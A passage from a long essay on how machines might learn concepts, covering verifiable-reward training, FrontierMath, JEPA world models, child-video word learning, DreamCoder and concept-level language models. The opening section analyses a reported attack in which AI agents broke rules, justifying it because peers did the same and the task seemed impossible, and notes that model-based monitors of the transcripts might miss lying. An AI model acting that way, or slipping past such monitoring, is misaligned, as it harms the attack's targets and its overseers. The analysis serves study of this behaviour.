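But an agent can know that a rule excludes an act without judging that the act is wrong, as people do when they cross an empty road against a red light. One agent in the July attack wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Read literally, this is a judgement that continuing was right. In the four steps that Zhu and Lazar distinguish, the agent identified a relevant fact, treated it as a consideration, and then gave it too little weight. That would be a failure of judgement by an agent that knew the rule. The excuse that an attack was harmless might even have been correct in the Institute's tests, if GPT-6 Astra had realised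 that the targets were simulated.

The same sentences could also be rationalisations. Training rewards agents for completing tasks, and an agent already set on finishing might produce whatever justification came easily. Jain's remark about pushing through obstacles fits this explanation, because an agent that persists more could commit more violations even if its ability to judge stayed the same. The remark is weak evidence, though, because no one has reported changing a model's persistence while keeping everything else the same.

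Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of why a model acts as it does, just as the rules that models stated for ConceptARC puzzles may not have been the ones they used. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR's investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not notice the copies lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

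Without the written reasoning, the actions would be even weaker evidence of how the system judges values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people applies equally to machines. An agent that sees nothing wrong with an attack behaves just like one that disapproves of it but cares more about its score. Sycophancy raises the same problem, because a model that praises a selfish act may have missed the selfishness or noticed it and kept quiet.

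Experiments could narrow this down. Researchers could describe the same act to a sycophantic model from the other party's side and see whether its verdict changes. They could ask a fresh copy of an agent to assess a description of the attack. If it condemned the attack, the model would at least be able to reach that verdict, although it might only be predicting what people would say. They could also test whether agents stop when their tasks are solvable, when other agents no longer encourage them, or when the harm to the victim is greater.

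According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to ask not only what agents did but also whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's August investigation. METR also could not run such experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

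## Research programmes that expect understanding to come from learning

Many AI researchers expect machines to acquire concepts by learning, without anyone first defining what a concept is. They disagree about what the machines should learn from. OpenAI and its closest competitors have large language models practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants machines to learn mainly by predicting video. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want machines to learn from the results of their own actions.

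### Practice on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of Olmo's training, repeats a short loop, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes:

1. The training program gives the model a question.
2. The model writes several candidate answers.
3. A verifier, usually another program, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the rewarded answers become more likely and the others less likely.

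*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a popular version, group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used for R1. It compares the reward for each answer with the average for its group. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and the update favours what the right answers did differently. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A large part of the difficulty is therefore finding any right answers to reward.

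Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the version it started as. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The loop suits mathematics and code because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A program can compare a number with the known solution, run code on test cases, or check a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy, so it can practise on far more problems than people could mark, and it may find solutions no person has written down.

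### The rise on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems in its hardest tier, and one problem can take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The best score on this tier was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded up to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

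The first and last scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in the top tier, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the top tier was faulty, and every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the old version. Even under these extreme assumptions, the corrections would explain less than half of the rise.

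OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 top-tier problems Epoch used for testing. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the ones OpenAI had not seen. GPT-6 Astra's score is too high for it to have failed many unseen problems, assuming Epoch also withheld some from OpenAI in the corrected version.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from practice on checkable answers, because OpenAI also credits pretraining and alignment research in its announcement. The success was also uneven. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that, in the tables that report the 97.6%, the model ranked last on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects.

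The remaining mathematical tests use problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, on a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%). That score is poor only by the standard of solving all 68, since mathematicians had not settled any of them.

### Concepts that no program can check

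Sceptics can accept all these results and still say they reveal little about concepts such as "promise" or "apt analogy", which have no verifier. Even where a verifier exists, a wrong answer can pass its check. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that many checks can only detect errors, so a pass means only that they found none. A program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing the three sorted lists, much as LOOK-UP stores a table of falling times.

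*What Broke & Why* (2026) rates this gap between the check and the goal as small for mathematics but larger for questions answered by searching, where the reward often measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris or Lyon" gets half marks under the usual formula.

One way to go beyond exact checks is to have a language model mark each answer against a checklist. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the reward can be the share of items the answer satisfies, so a haiku that met three of four requirements would score 0.75. *Soft-SVeRL* acknowledges that the marker can make mistakes and that partial credit can reward unfinished work. A further problem with teaching a concept this way is that the marker must already be able to apply it.

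The best evidence against the sceptics is that training on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 26.5 to 64.2. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions left it at 25.5, so the gain did not come just from seeing more mathematics.

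What the model learned is less clear. The practice may mainly have taught the base model to address the question and finish its answer. Language models also score the answers in Arena-Hard, and they may give high scores to answers that merely look good. The potemkin experiments tested the use of concepts more directly, and reasoning models were more consistent in them but not better at every task.

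*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that checkable rewards capture only a narrow notion of quality and that subjective tasks still need human feedback. OpenAI, however, claims that GPT-6 Astra handles demanding professional work with unmatched judgement.

### Why LeCun's networks do not predict pixels

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun explained at a conference in July 2026 why he thinks large language models are a dead end. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA for video learns by predicting hidden parts of a scene, much as a language model learns by predicting missing text, but it does not try to reproduce the picture.

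Suppose the hidden part shows a tree on a windy day. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a guess of 0.5 has the lowest expected squared error, so a network trained to predict pixels by minimising that error learns to produce a grey blur. It also uses much of its capacity on leaves. A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the hidden part, a list of numbers that can record where the branch is going and omit the leaves.

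Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the best-known network of this kind. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁.

Here y is a video and x is the same video with some patches removed. The encoder E turns x into a representation. From this representation and the markers Δ, which give the positions of the missing patches, the predictor P predicts the representation of those patches. A second encoder, Ē, computes the target from the whole video. The bars with the small 1 mean "add up the absolute differences", so if the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

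This loss would be zero if the encoders produced the same list for every video, because the predictor would always be right, but the representation would contain no information. Researchers call this collapse, and V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against it. First, the stop-gradient term, sg, prevents training from reducing the loss by changing the target. Second, the weights of Ē are a slowly moving average of E's weights. After each step, each weight in Ē might be 99.9% its old value and 0.1% the value in E, so the two encoders cannot quickly settle on a constant together. These safeguards make collapse unlikely in practice but do not rule it out, because a constant would still give a loss of zero.

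### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained small classifiers on its representations. One classifier identified the movement in short clips with 77.3% accuracy. Another used video of people cooking to produce five predictions of what they would do one second later. Averaged over the different kinds of action, the five predictions included the correct action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

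For the robot experiments, the researchers trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated remotely. This predictor takes a proposed movement as well as the current view, and predicts the representation of what the camera will see next. The researchers give the system a photograph of the goal. It tests 800 possible movements in the predictor, refines them over ten rounds, and chooses one whose predicted result is close to the representation of the photograph. The arm makes that movement, and the process repeats.

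The team tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The success rates, in percentages, were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with the robot predictor | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
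| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65 | 10 |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tried Cosmos, which generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every detail is wasteful. However, Cosmos's developers did not design it to control robots, and it evaluated only a tenth as many movements in each round as V-JEPA 2 did.

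The robot succeeded with a good deal of help from the researchers, who tried various camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, because predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Assran and colleagues leave planning further ahead and accepting goals stated in words to future work. For now, someone who wants the robot to put a cup in a certain place has to show it a photograph of the goal, and this method cannot convey the many concepts that cannot be photographed.

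### LeCun's company and a theorem

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. It quotes the chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying the project "starts with fundamental research". LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* says the company had no product or research result of its own at that point.

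The most interesting result since then is a theorem about LeJEPA, a version that prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which they cannot have if they are all identical. *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind its inputs, up to a rotation. If the true variables are two angles a and b, for instance, the network might represent them as (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, which rotates the pair by 45 degrees but keeps the same information.

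The networks trained on orbits had no such guarantee, so researchers could only check afterwards whether a network had found the force or the ellipse. But this one requires the true variables to have a Gaussian distribution and the data to cover the possibilities roughly evenly. In a simulation of a robot arm with two joints, the network recovered the angles almost perfectly when the arm's positions were spread evenly (R² about 0.95). When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This weakens the programme's comparison with children, who seldom move their arms evenly through every position. Tech Times also reports that a second paper from LeCun's group found current models brittle.

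Outsiders know little about what AMI Labs has built. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, cites AMI Labs as an example of how little the leading world-model companies disclose.

### A rival that predicts pixels

LeCun was still arguing against pixel prediction in September 2026, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. By then, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had obtained good results from pixel prediction with much less data, in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their network takes one frame of a video and 10% of the patches of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches mainly show how those things have moved.

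To find an object, the researchers shift one patch in the input and see what else moves in the predicted frame. Patches that move together belong to the same object. This works without labelled examples of objects.

They trained one version on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. This version judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and in most categories it predicted almost perfectly what would happen when a hand pushed or lifted something. A V-JEPA 2 network trained on the same videos did worse, although the original V-JEPA 2, trained on a million hours of video, did about as well at predicting the effects of the hand. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers obtained answers from each network, since V-JEPA 2 normally needs a trained classifier to turn its representations into answers.

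Aw and colleagues admit that their network's predictions blur when the future is uncertain, which is LeCun's objection. They also say they have not addressed how named categories arise. Their network can pick out a cup as a single object, but it does not group it with other cups.

### Learning from the results of actions

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, forecast that a new generation of agents will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", whereas today's language models learn mostly from human writing. The forecast continues an argument Sutton made in 2019. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it as the claim that the largest advances have come from systems that have a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge, and that learn to improve themselves.

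In his slides for the Deep RL Course, Sutton writes that "to know is to predict experience". On this view, an agent knows what "slippery" means if it can predict what will happen when it steps on ice. The definition leaves no separate problem of grounding, because knowledge is about experience from the start. It is less obvious what experience an agent would have to predict to know what "valid" or "unfair" means.

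The programme's successes are impressive but come from unusual environments. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which learned board games. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) connects the essay with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements. A game has a winner and a formal proof is either valid or not, so these systems had the advantage of learning from results that could be checked, as do language models that practise on checkable answers. Everyday life provides plenty of experience but no score, so somebody has to choose the agent's reward.

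Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with about $1 billion in reported funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). The forecast describes agents that nobody has built yet.

### One child's view

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an older and much smaller experiment, which tested whether a network could learn everyday words from a child's experience. The experiment used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

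The researchers trained two connected networks, one for frames and one for utterances. Training moved the representations of a frame and an utterance closer together if the frame and utterance had occurred at the same time, and further apart if they had not. The training data had no labels showing which word went with which object.

In the test, the system had to match a word to one of four pictures. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts common in the child's life, such as "ball" and "crib". After training with the frames and utterances shuffled, it scored 26.7%, about what guessing would give. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, scored only 66.7%, so some of the pictures were probably hard for any system.

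It did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. On 64 concepts shown as single objects against a white background, it scored 34.7%, while CLIP, which had seen many such pictures, scored 99.4%. The system also made the same kind of mistake as Dreyfus's tank detector by learning to associate "hand" with sand, because the people around the child mostly mentioned hands when the child was playing in sand.

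Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with three children, using automatic transcripts. Training on entirely different videos of the first child gave 57.1% on the original test, so the system had not simply memorised particular scenes. But with about 3.5 times as much data as in 2024, the score reached only 63.2%. On a new test with 41 concepts, the best systems for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

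These systems went through shuffled recordings many times, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on the recordings once, in chronological order, while replaying stored earlier material. It came much closer than earlier methods of this kind to matching the performance of repeated training. Aw and colleagues also found that their network did about as well when it was trained on one child's videos once, in order of the child's age.

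None of these systems had a body. The child chose where to look and what to pick up, and the networks learned from the recordings. Vong and colleagues expect this to hide some of the benefits of active learning, and they say the links between words and people's beliefs and intentions are outside the scope of their study.

### How the programmes answer the four questions

| | Checkable answers | JEPA | Learning from experience |
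|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a procedure another team could follow? | Yes | Yes for V-JEPA 2, but AMI Labs discloses little | Yes for the child-video systems, no for the agents in Silver and Sutton's forecast |
| Has anyone built something with it? | Yes | Yes | Yes for games, proofs and simple words |
| Does it work beyond the training cases? | Very well in mathematics, uncertainly elsewhere | In new laboratories, on short tasks with pictured goals | Weakly for words, at 34.7% on unfamiliar pictures |
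| Can anyone verify the ability? | The answers, where a checker exists | The variables, where researchers already know them | Whether a word matches a picture |

All three programmes have produced working procedures, but each verifies a narrower ability than understanding a concept. Choosing the right picture for "ball" shows that a system can recognise balls, but someone who understands the word can also say whether a flat football is still a ball. Researchers could use more varied tests to examine such abilities for simple concepts, and nothing in the child-video method prevents them from doing so.

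Abstract concepts are harder for all three. Language models have the best chance, because people write about promises and fairness far more than cameras can record them, but mathematics cannot supply the missing verifier. A model can learn directly from video what happens when someone drops a cup, but it has hardly any way to learn from video that the person had promised to look after it.

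## Research programmes that build concepts in by design

The concepts that researchers find in a trained network may not be stable, because only a fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features reappear when they retrain it from a different random start. Shani uses this to argue that developers should choose how a model represents concepts as deliberately as they choose its attention mechanism. *From Found to Designed* maps the ways to do this by the stage at which concepts enter a language model and by their source. The map is shown here with a few examples. A knowledge graph is a network of recorded facts such as "a cat is a mammal".

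| Stage | Concepts taken from the model itself | Concepts taken from human sources |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict a meaning that several wordings share | Predict facts or word senses as well as words |
| Architecture | Add layers that work on concept representations | Connect the layers to a knowledge graph |
| Writing an answer | Group candidate words by meaning before choosing | Follow links in a knowledge graph |
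| After training | Look for features with a sparse autoencoder | Check the answer against a knowledge graph |

If a text continues "I phoned my" with "mother", ordinary training penalises a model for expecting "mum", while a concept-level objective could accept either word. Shani reports that such objectives need fairly few resources and have made models more robust, but they leave the network as hard to interpret as before. Changing the architecture lets researchers locate and edit a concept, but it requires a more drastic redesign.

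Giving a concept its own place in the model does not ensure that the model can combine it with others. A model could have one unit for "inside" and another for "red box" and still fail on "inside the red box". Computer programs have had explicit rules of combination from the start. Shani thinks that representations with such rules would help, but finds them largely unexplored in language models.

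### A concept as a short program

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that fits some examples. Suppose it has to learn "remove the top and bottom objects", the ConceptARC rule that Gemini got wrong. It has two pairs of grids to learn from. Numbering the objects by their size in cells and listing them from top to bottom, the grids contain:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1, 5, 4, 2 | 5, 4 |
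| Pair B | 6, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 4 |

The programming language has eight instructions, including "sort by height" (top object first), "sort by size" (smallest first), "drop first" and "drop last". The computer scores each candidate program by

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program).

The first factor on the right measures fit. Here it is 1 if the program turns both "before" grids into the "after" grids, and 0 otherwise. The other factor favours short programs. If all eight instructions are equally likely, each instruction in the program multiplies this factor by 1/8, so a program with three instructions gets 1/512.

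"Sort by size, drop first, drop first" removes the two smallest objects. This fits pair A, but in pair B it removes the objects of sizes 2 and 3, which leaves the wrong ones. "Sort by height, drop first, drop last" is just as short and fits both pairs. A program could also fit both by storing the two "after" grids cell by cell, as LOOK-UP stored its distances, but it would be far longer and so score far lower. The sort-by-height program also works on any new grid with at least two objects.

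Fit and length do not always select the right rule. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule about sizes and colour numbers fitted every demonstration. A designer could make that rule impossible to write by leaving out of the language any instruction that puts colours in order. But the designer would have to know in advance that the order of colours is irrelevant.

The main practical obstacle is the number of candidate programs. The language has 512 programs with three instructions and over a billion with ten. For decades, engineers coped by designing a special language and search method for each kind of problem.

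### DreamCoder's growing library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that extends its own language. It repeats a cycle with three phases:

1. **Solving.** The system searches for short programs that solve the training problems, and a neural network suggests which instructions to try first.
2. **Abstracting.** It rewrites the solutions to expose parts they have in common, and adds the most useful parts to its library as new instructions.
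3. **Dreaming.** It makes up problems by running random programs from the library, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and the earlier ones.

In the object puzzle, suppose ten solutions contain "drop first, drop last". Making this pair a single instruction, "trim", adds two instructions to the library to define it, but removes ten from the solutions. The top-and-bottom rule is now "sort by height, trim". With nine instructions to choose from, there are 81 two-instruction programs, compared with the 512 three-instruction programs that the computer had to consider before. DreamCoder applies the same test to its whole library, looking for the version that minimises the combined length of the library and the rewritten solutions.

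DreamCoder learned to solve problems about lists of numbers by building on its earlier solutions. It learned to filter a list, used this to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and then sorted whole lists. Its sorting program made five calls to the library of functions it had learned. The same program written in the instructions it started with would have needed 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding that longer version by brute force would have taken over 10⁷² years.

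They also tested it on 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of them before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Given numerical data that obeyed 60 physical laws and identities, it learned 93% of them. It first built the basics of vector algebra and then a general inverse-square rule, which it used for both gravity and electric force. Vafa and colleagues' orbit networks produced nonsensical force laws, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because DreamCoder received the relevant quantities as numbers and did not have to work them out from trajectories.

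DreamCoder comes close to being a method for producing concepts on purpose. It builds a library of what it has learned, in code that people can read and run. But each experiment covered one domain, and the researchers picked the problems and starting instructions. They concentrated on problems with crisp solutions, and wrote that common sense and natural language would demand "much more innovation".

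### Language models that write the programs

A language model can now take the place of DreamCoder's search, because it can write plausible programs in an ordinary language such as Python. The computer runs each program on the puzzle's examples, returns the errors to the model and asks for a better version. In *Solution Summary*, an account of an entry in the 2025 ARC competition, ironbar prefers code to direct answers because code can be checked and then improved. A conference session for programming-language researchers, POPL's *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), described language models as a powerful but opaque new engine for their field.

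Running a program also avoids one kind of potemkin. GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then break it because nothing forced the model to use its definition. If the definition is a program and that program produces the answer, the answer must follow the definition, though the program may still be wrong.

*ARC Prize 2025*, by the competition's organisers (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), describes such cycles of proposing, checking and revising as the year's main theme. The company Poetiq used one to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. One competitor, E. Pang, had a system write Python programs and build up a library of reusable parts, much as DreamCoder did.

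However, the top three entries in the competition relied on neural networks, and the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. It used test-time training, in which a network's weights keep changing as it trains on the new puzzle's examples. Chollet and colleagues also count this as refining a program, one encoded in the weights. People cannot read weights as they can read DreamCoder's library, so success in a category this broad is weak evidence about whether machines need explicit concepts.

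CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, won a prize in the same competition and is a better example of the principle behind program synthesis. It has only 76,000 weights and no earlier training. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of it. This method solved 20% of the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Large language models score much higher, but only after training on trillions of tokens.

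*ReaComp* (2026) turns language models' written reasoning into reusable symbolic solvers, rather than writing a new program for every problem. These solvers completed many tasks without calling the model and helped it with some harder ones. A concept that first appeared in a model's reasoning thus becomes fixed software that people can inspect.

Chollet and Knoop have founded a company, Ndea, to develop program synthesis further. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) had argued that deep learning would not be enough to beat the benchmark. In the system Chollet has in mind, as described by The Decoder, deep learning would extract reusable abstractions from large amounts of data and suggest which to try on a new problem, and a symbolic search would assemble them into a program. Any resulting new abstraction would go into a shared library.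 The system resembles DreamCoder, but with one library for all kinds of problems.

In a description of itself reposted by Zero G Talent, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012, just before that field took off. In April 2026 Ndea posted that it was "trying to build a new branch of machine learning", which it calls symbolic descent. This statement describes a goal and does not yet provide evidence that the approach works.

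### Models that predict sentences

Other researchers keep the neural network but change what it predicts. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a model that predicts the next sentence instead of the next token. An existing system called SONAR turns each sentence, in any of up to 200 languages, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model predicts the list for the next sentence, and SONAR turns that list back into words.

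Training such a model to minimise the squared error, which is the obvious method, causes the problem that LeCun found with pixels. A story can continue in many ways, and the model learns to predict the average of their representations, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, a summary on a discussion forum, reports that the basic version with 1.6 billion weights scored 0.482 out of 1 for coherence. A version of the same size that used diffusion, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step, scored 0.968. An ordinary token-predicting model of that size scored higher still.

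Barrault and colleagues then trained a version with 7 billion weights on about 2.7 trillion tokens. It generalised to many languages better than existing language models of its size, probably partly because SONAR already placed sentences from different languages in the same space. A later system, *SONAR-LLM*, keeps the sentence representations but takes its training signal from tokens again, which removes the need for diffusion.

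Barrault and colleagues treated each sentence as a concept to show that the approach was feasible. But a sentence such as "The dog slept" describes a situation, so it is not a concept in the sense used here. A model could represent that sentence without being able to determine whether a wolf is a dog.

### Models that predict features

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, kept next-token prediction and added something closer to concepts. They took features that a sparse autoencoder had found in GPT-2, a small older model, and trained new models to predict the most relevant ones. The procedure has four steps:

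1. GPT-2 reads the training text, and the autoencoder lists its features at each token.
2. The researchers estimate how strongly each feature affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token, and select the most influential ones.
3. The new model learns to predict the selected features from its own internal activity.
4. It compresses its predictions into a single vector and inserts this among its token representations, where later layers can use it.

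Training minimises

token loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the features matter. The results below come from training on 20 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Weights | Accuracy, ordinary model (%) | Accuracy with concepts (%) | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity with concepts |
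|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 42.7 | 42.9 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| 386 million | 46.8 | 47.5 | 16.3 | 15.9 |
| 1.38 billion | 48.7 | 49.7 | 14.3 | 13.9 |

The improvement in perplexity stayed between 2% and 3% at every size. The accuracy gain seems to grow with size, reaching 1.0 points, but 0.6 of those points come from WinoGrande, a two-option test on which the ordinary 1.38-billion-weight model scored exactly at chance. In a longer run on 200 billion tokens, the largest model with concepts matched the ordinary one with 21.5% fewer tokens.

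That does not mean it needed 21.5% less computation, because the inserted vectors give the later layers more to process for each token. To test whether this extra processing explained the gains, Tack and colleagues gave a small model meaningless extra vectors instead, which required a similar amount of computation. The version with concepts still did better, so the features themselves must have helped.

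The researchers could also steer the model. When they strengthened a feature related to website addresses, the model began to recommend websites for buying tickets. This makes the design easier to control, but it inherits a weakness from GPT-2. Although the architecture has a designed place for concepts, the concepts are still ones that an autoencoder happened to find.

Later work has not shown much larger gains. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) added layers that predict concepts covering several tokens. In one comparison, two extra layers raised average accuracy by 0.2 points, six raised it by 0.8 and ten by only 0.2. But the method's advantage on ordinary text prediction grew as the training passages became longer.

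*Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) left the weights of a larger model, Mistral-7B, unchanged. It added new internal directions when the model failed and kept those that gave a good fit for their length. The paper reports consistent improvements on five reasoning benchmarks with less than 5% more computation. The method applies DreamCoder's preference for short descriptions to a neural network, but people cannot read the new directions as they would a program.

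In some recent models, a "concept" is little more than a group of tokens. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) builds on systems that learn where to divide a text and compress each stretch into one unit, largely to control how much computation they use. Shani warns that working above the level of tokens is not the same as working with human concepts. A unit that covers "in the middle of the" may save computation without matching anything people would call a concept.

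### Cyc and the neurosymbolic revival

The most thorough attempt to build concepts in is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote down common sense by hand in formal logic, eventually as millions of facts and rules. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading ordinary text, but people had to keep entering knowledge.

Everyday rules also have too many exceptions. Birds fly, but not if they are penguins, dead, or in a small cage. Cyc's engineers divided its knowledge into contexts in which different rules held, but the system then had to determine which context applied. This is Dreyfus's objection that rules need further rules about when to apply them. Cyc had some commercial uses but did not produce general common sense.

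Scientific American reports that neural networks vastly outpaced symbolic systems in the early 2010s, and that many researchers now want to combine the two in "neurosymbolic" AI. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, interviewed in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Toward a Hybrid of Deep Learning and Symbolic AI*, has argued for such hybrids for decades. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on numbers that end in 0. Given a number that ends in 1, it tends to produce a copy ending in 0, because it has never had to produce anything else in that position. The program "output = input" works for every number because it uses a variable that can stand for any number.

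Modern networks trained on much more varied data rarely fail in such simple ways, but Marcus can point to successful hybrids. AlphaProof pairs a neural network with the proof checker Lean, and many language models run Python when they need exact answers. These systems show that symbols are useful as tools. They are weaker evidence that a machine needs built-in concepts, because Lean checks a proof without supplying a concept of "promise" or "inside". Tools do not always help with concepts either. On ConceptARC, o3 did no better when it could run Python.

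### What each design has achieved

Here are the answers these programmes give to the four questions about procedure, results, new cases and verification.

| Programme | Can another team follow it? | Has anyone built something? | Does it work on new cases? | Can anyone verify the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one domain | Yes, by reading and running the program |
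| Language models that write programs | Yes | Yes | Often, if examples can check the program | The program's rule, but not the model's understanding of it |
| Ndea | Only in outline | It was still trying in April 2026 | Unknown | Programs would be readable |
| Models that predict sentences or features | Yes | Yes, with up to 7 billion weights | Slightly better than ordinary models in some tests | Only in part, by steering features |
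| Cyc | Yes, with a great deal of labour | Yes | Only where its rules apply | Each rule, but not how well they cover a concept |

DreamCoder has the best answers, but only for concepts that a short program can capture. "Promise" is harder because a programmer would have to decide whether a nod counts, whether a child can make a promise, and whether "I'll try to come" is a promise or a way to avoid making one. People often settle such cases by considering why promises matter, so a program that sorted them correctly might need much of the human knowledge that Cyc's engineers failed to write down.

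Shani also points out that someone has to decide whose concepts to build in. Human definitions make a system easier to understand, but they may fix distinctions too early or impose one group's categories on everyone else. No shared benchmark measures how faithful, stable and combinable the concepts in different designs are, so even a clear improvement in one system is hard to compare with results from another.

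### The bitter lesson

The main objection to all these programmes is Sutton's argument against built-in knowledge, from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but search and learning, which are general methods that could use more computing power, eventually did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering knowledge rather than what they have already discovered.

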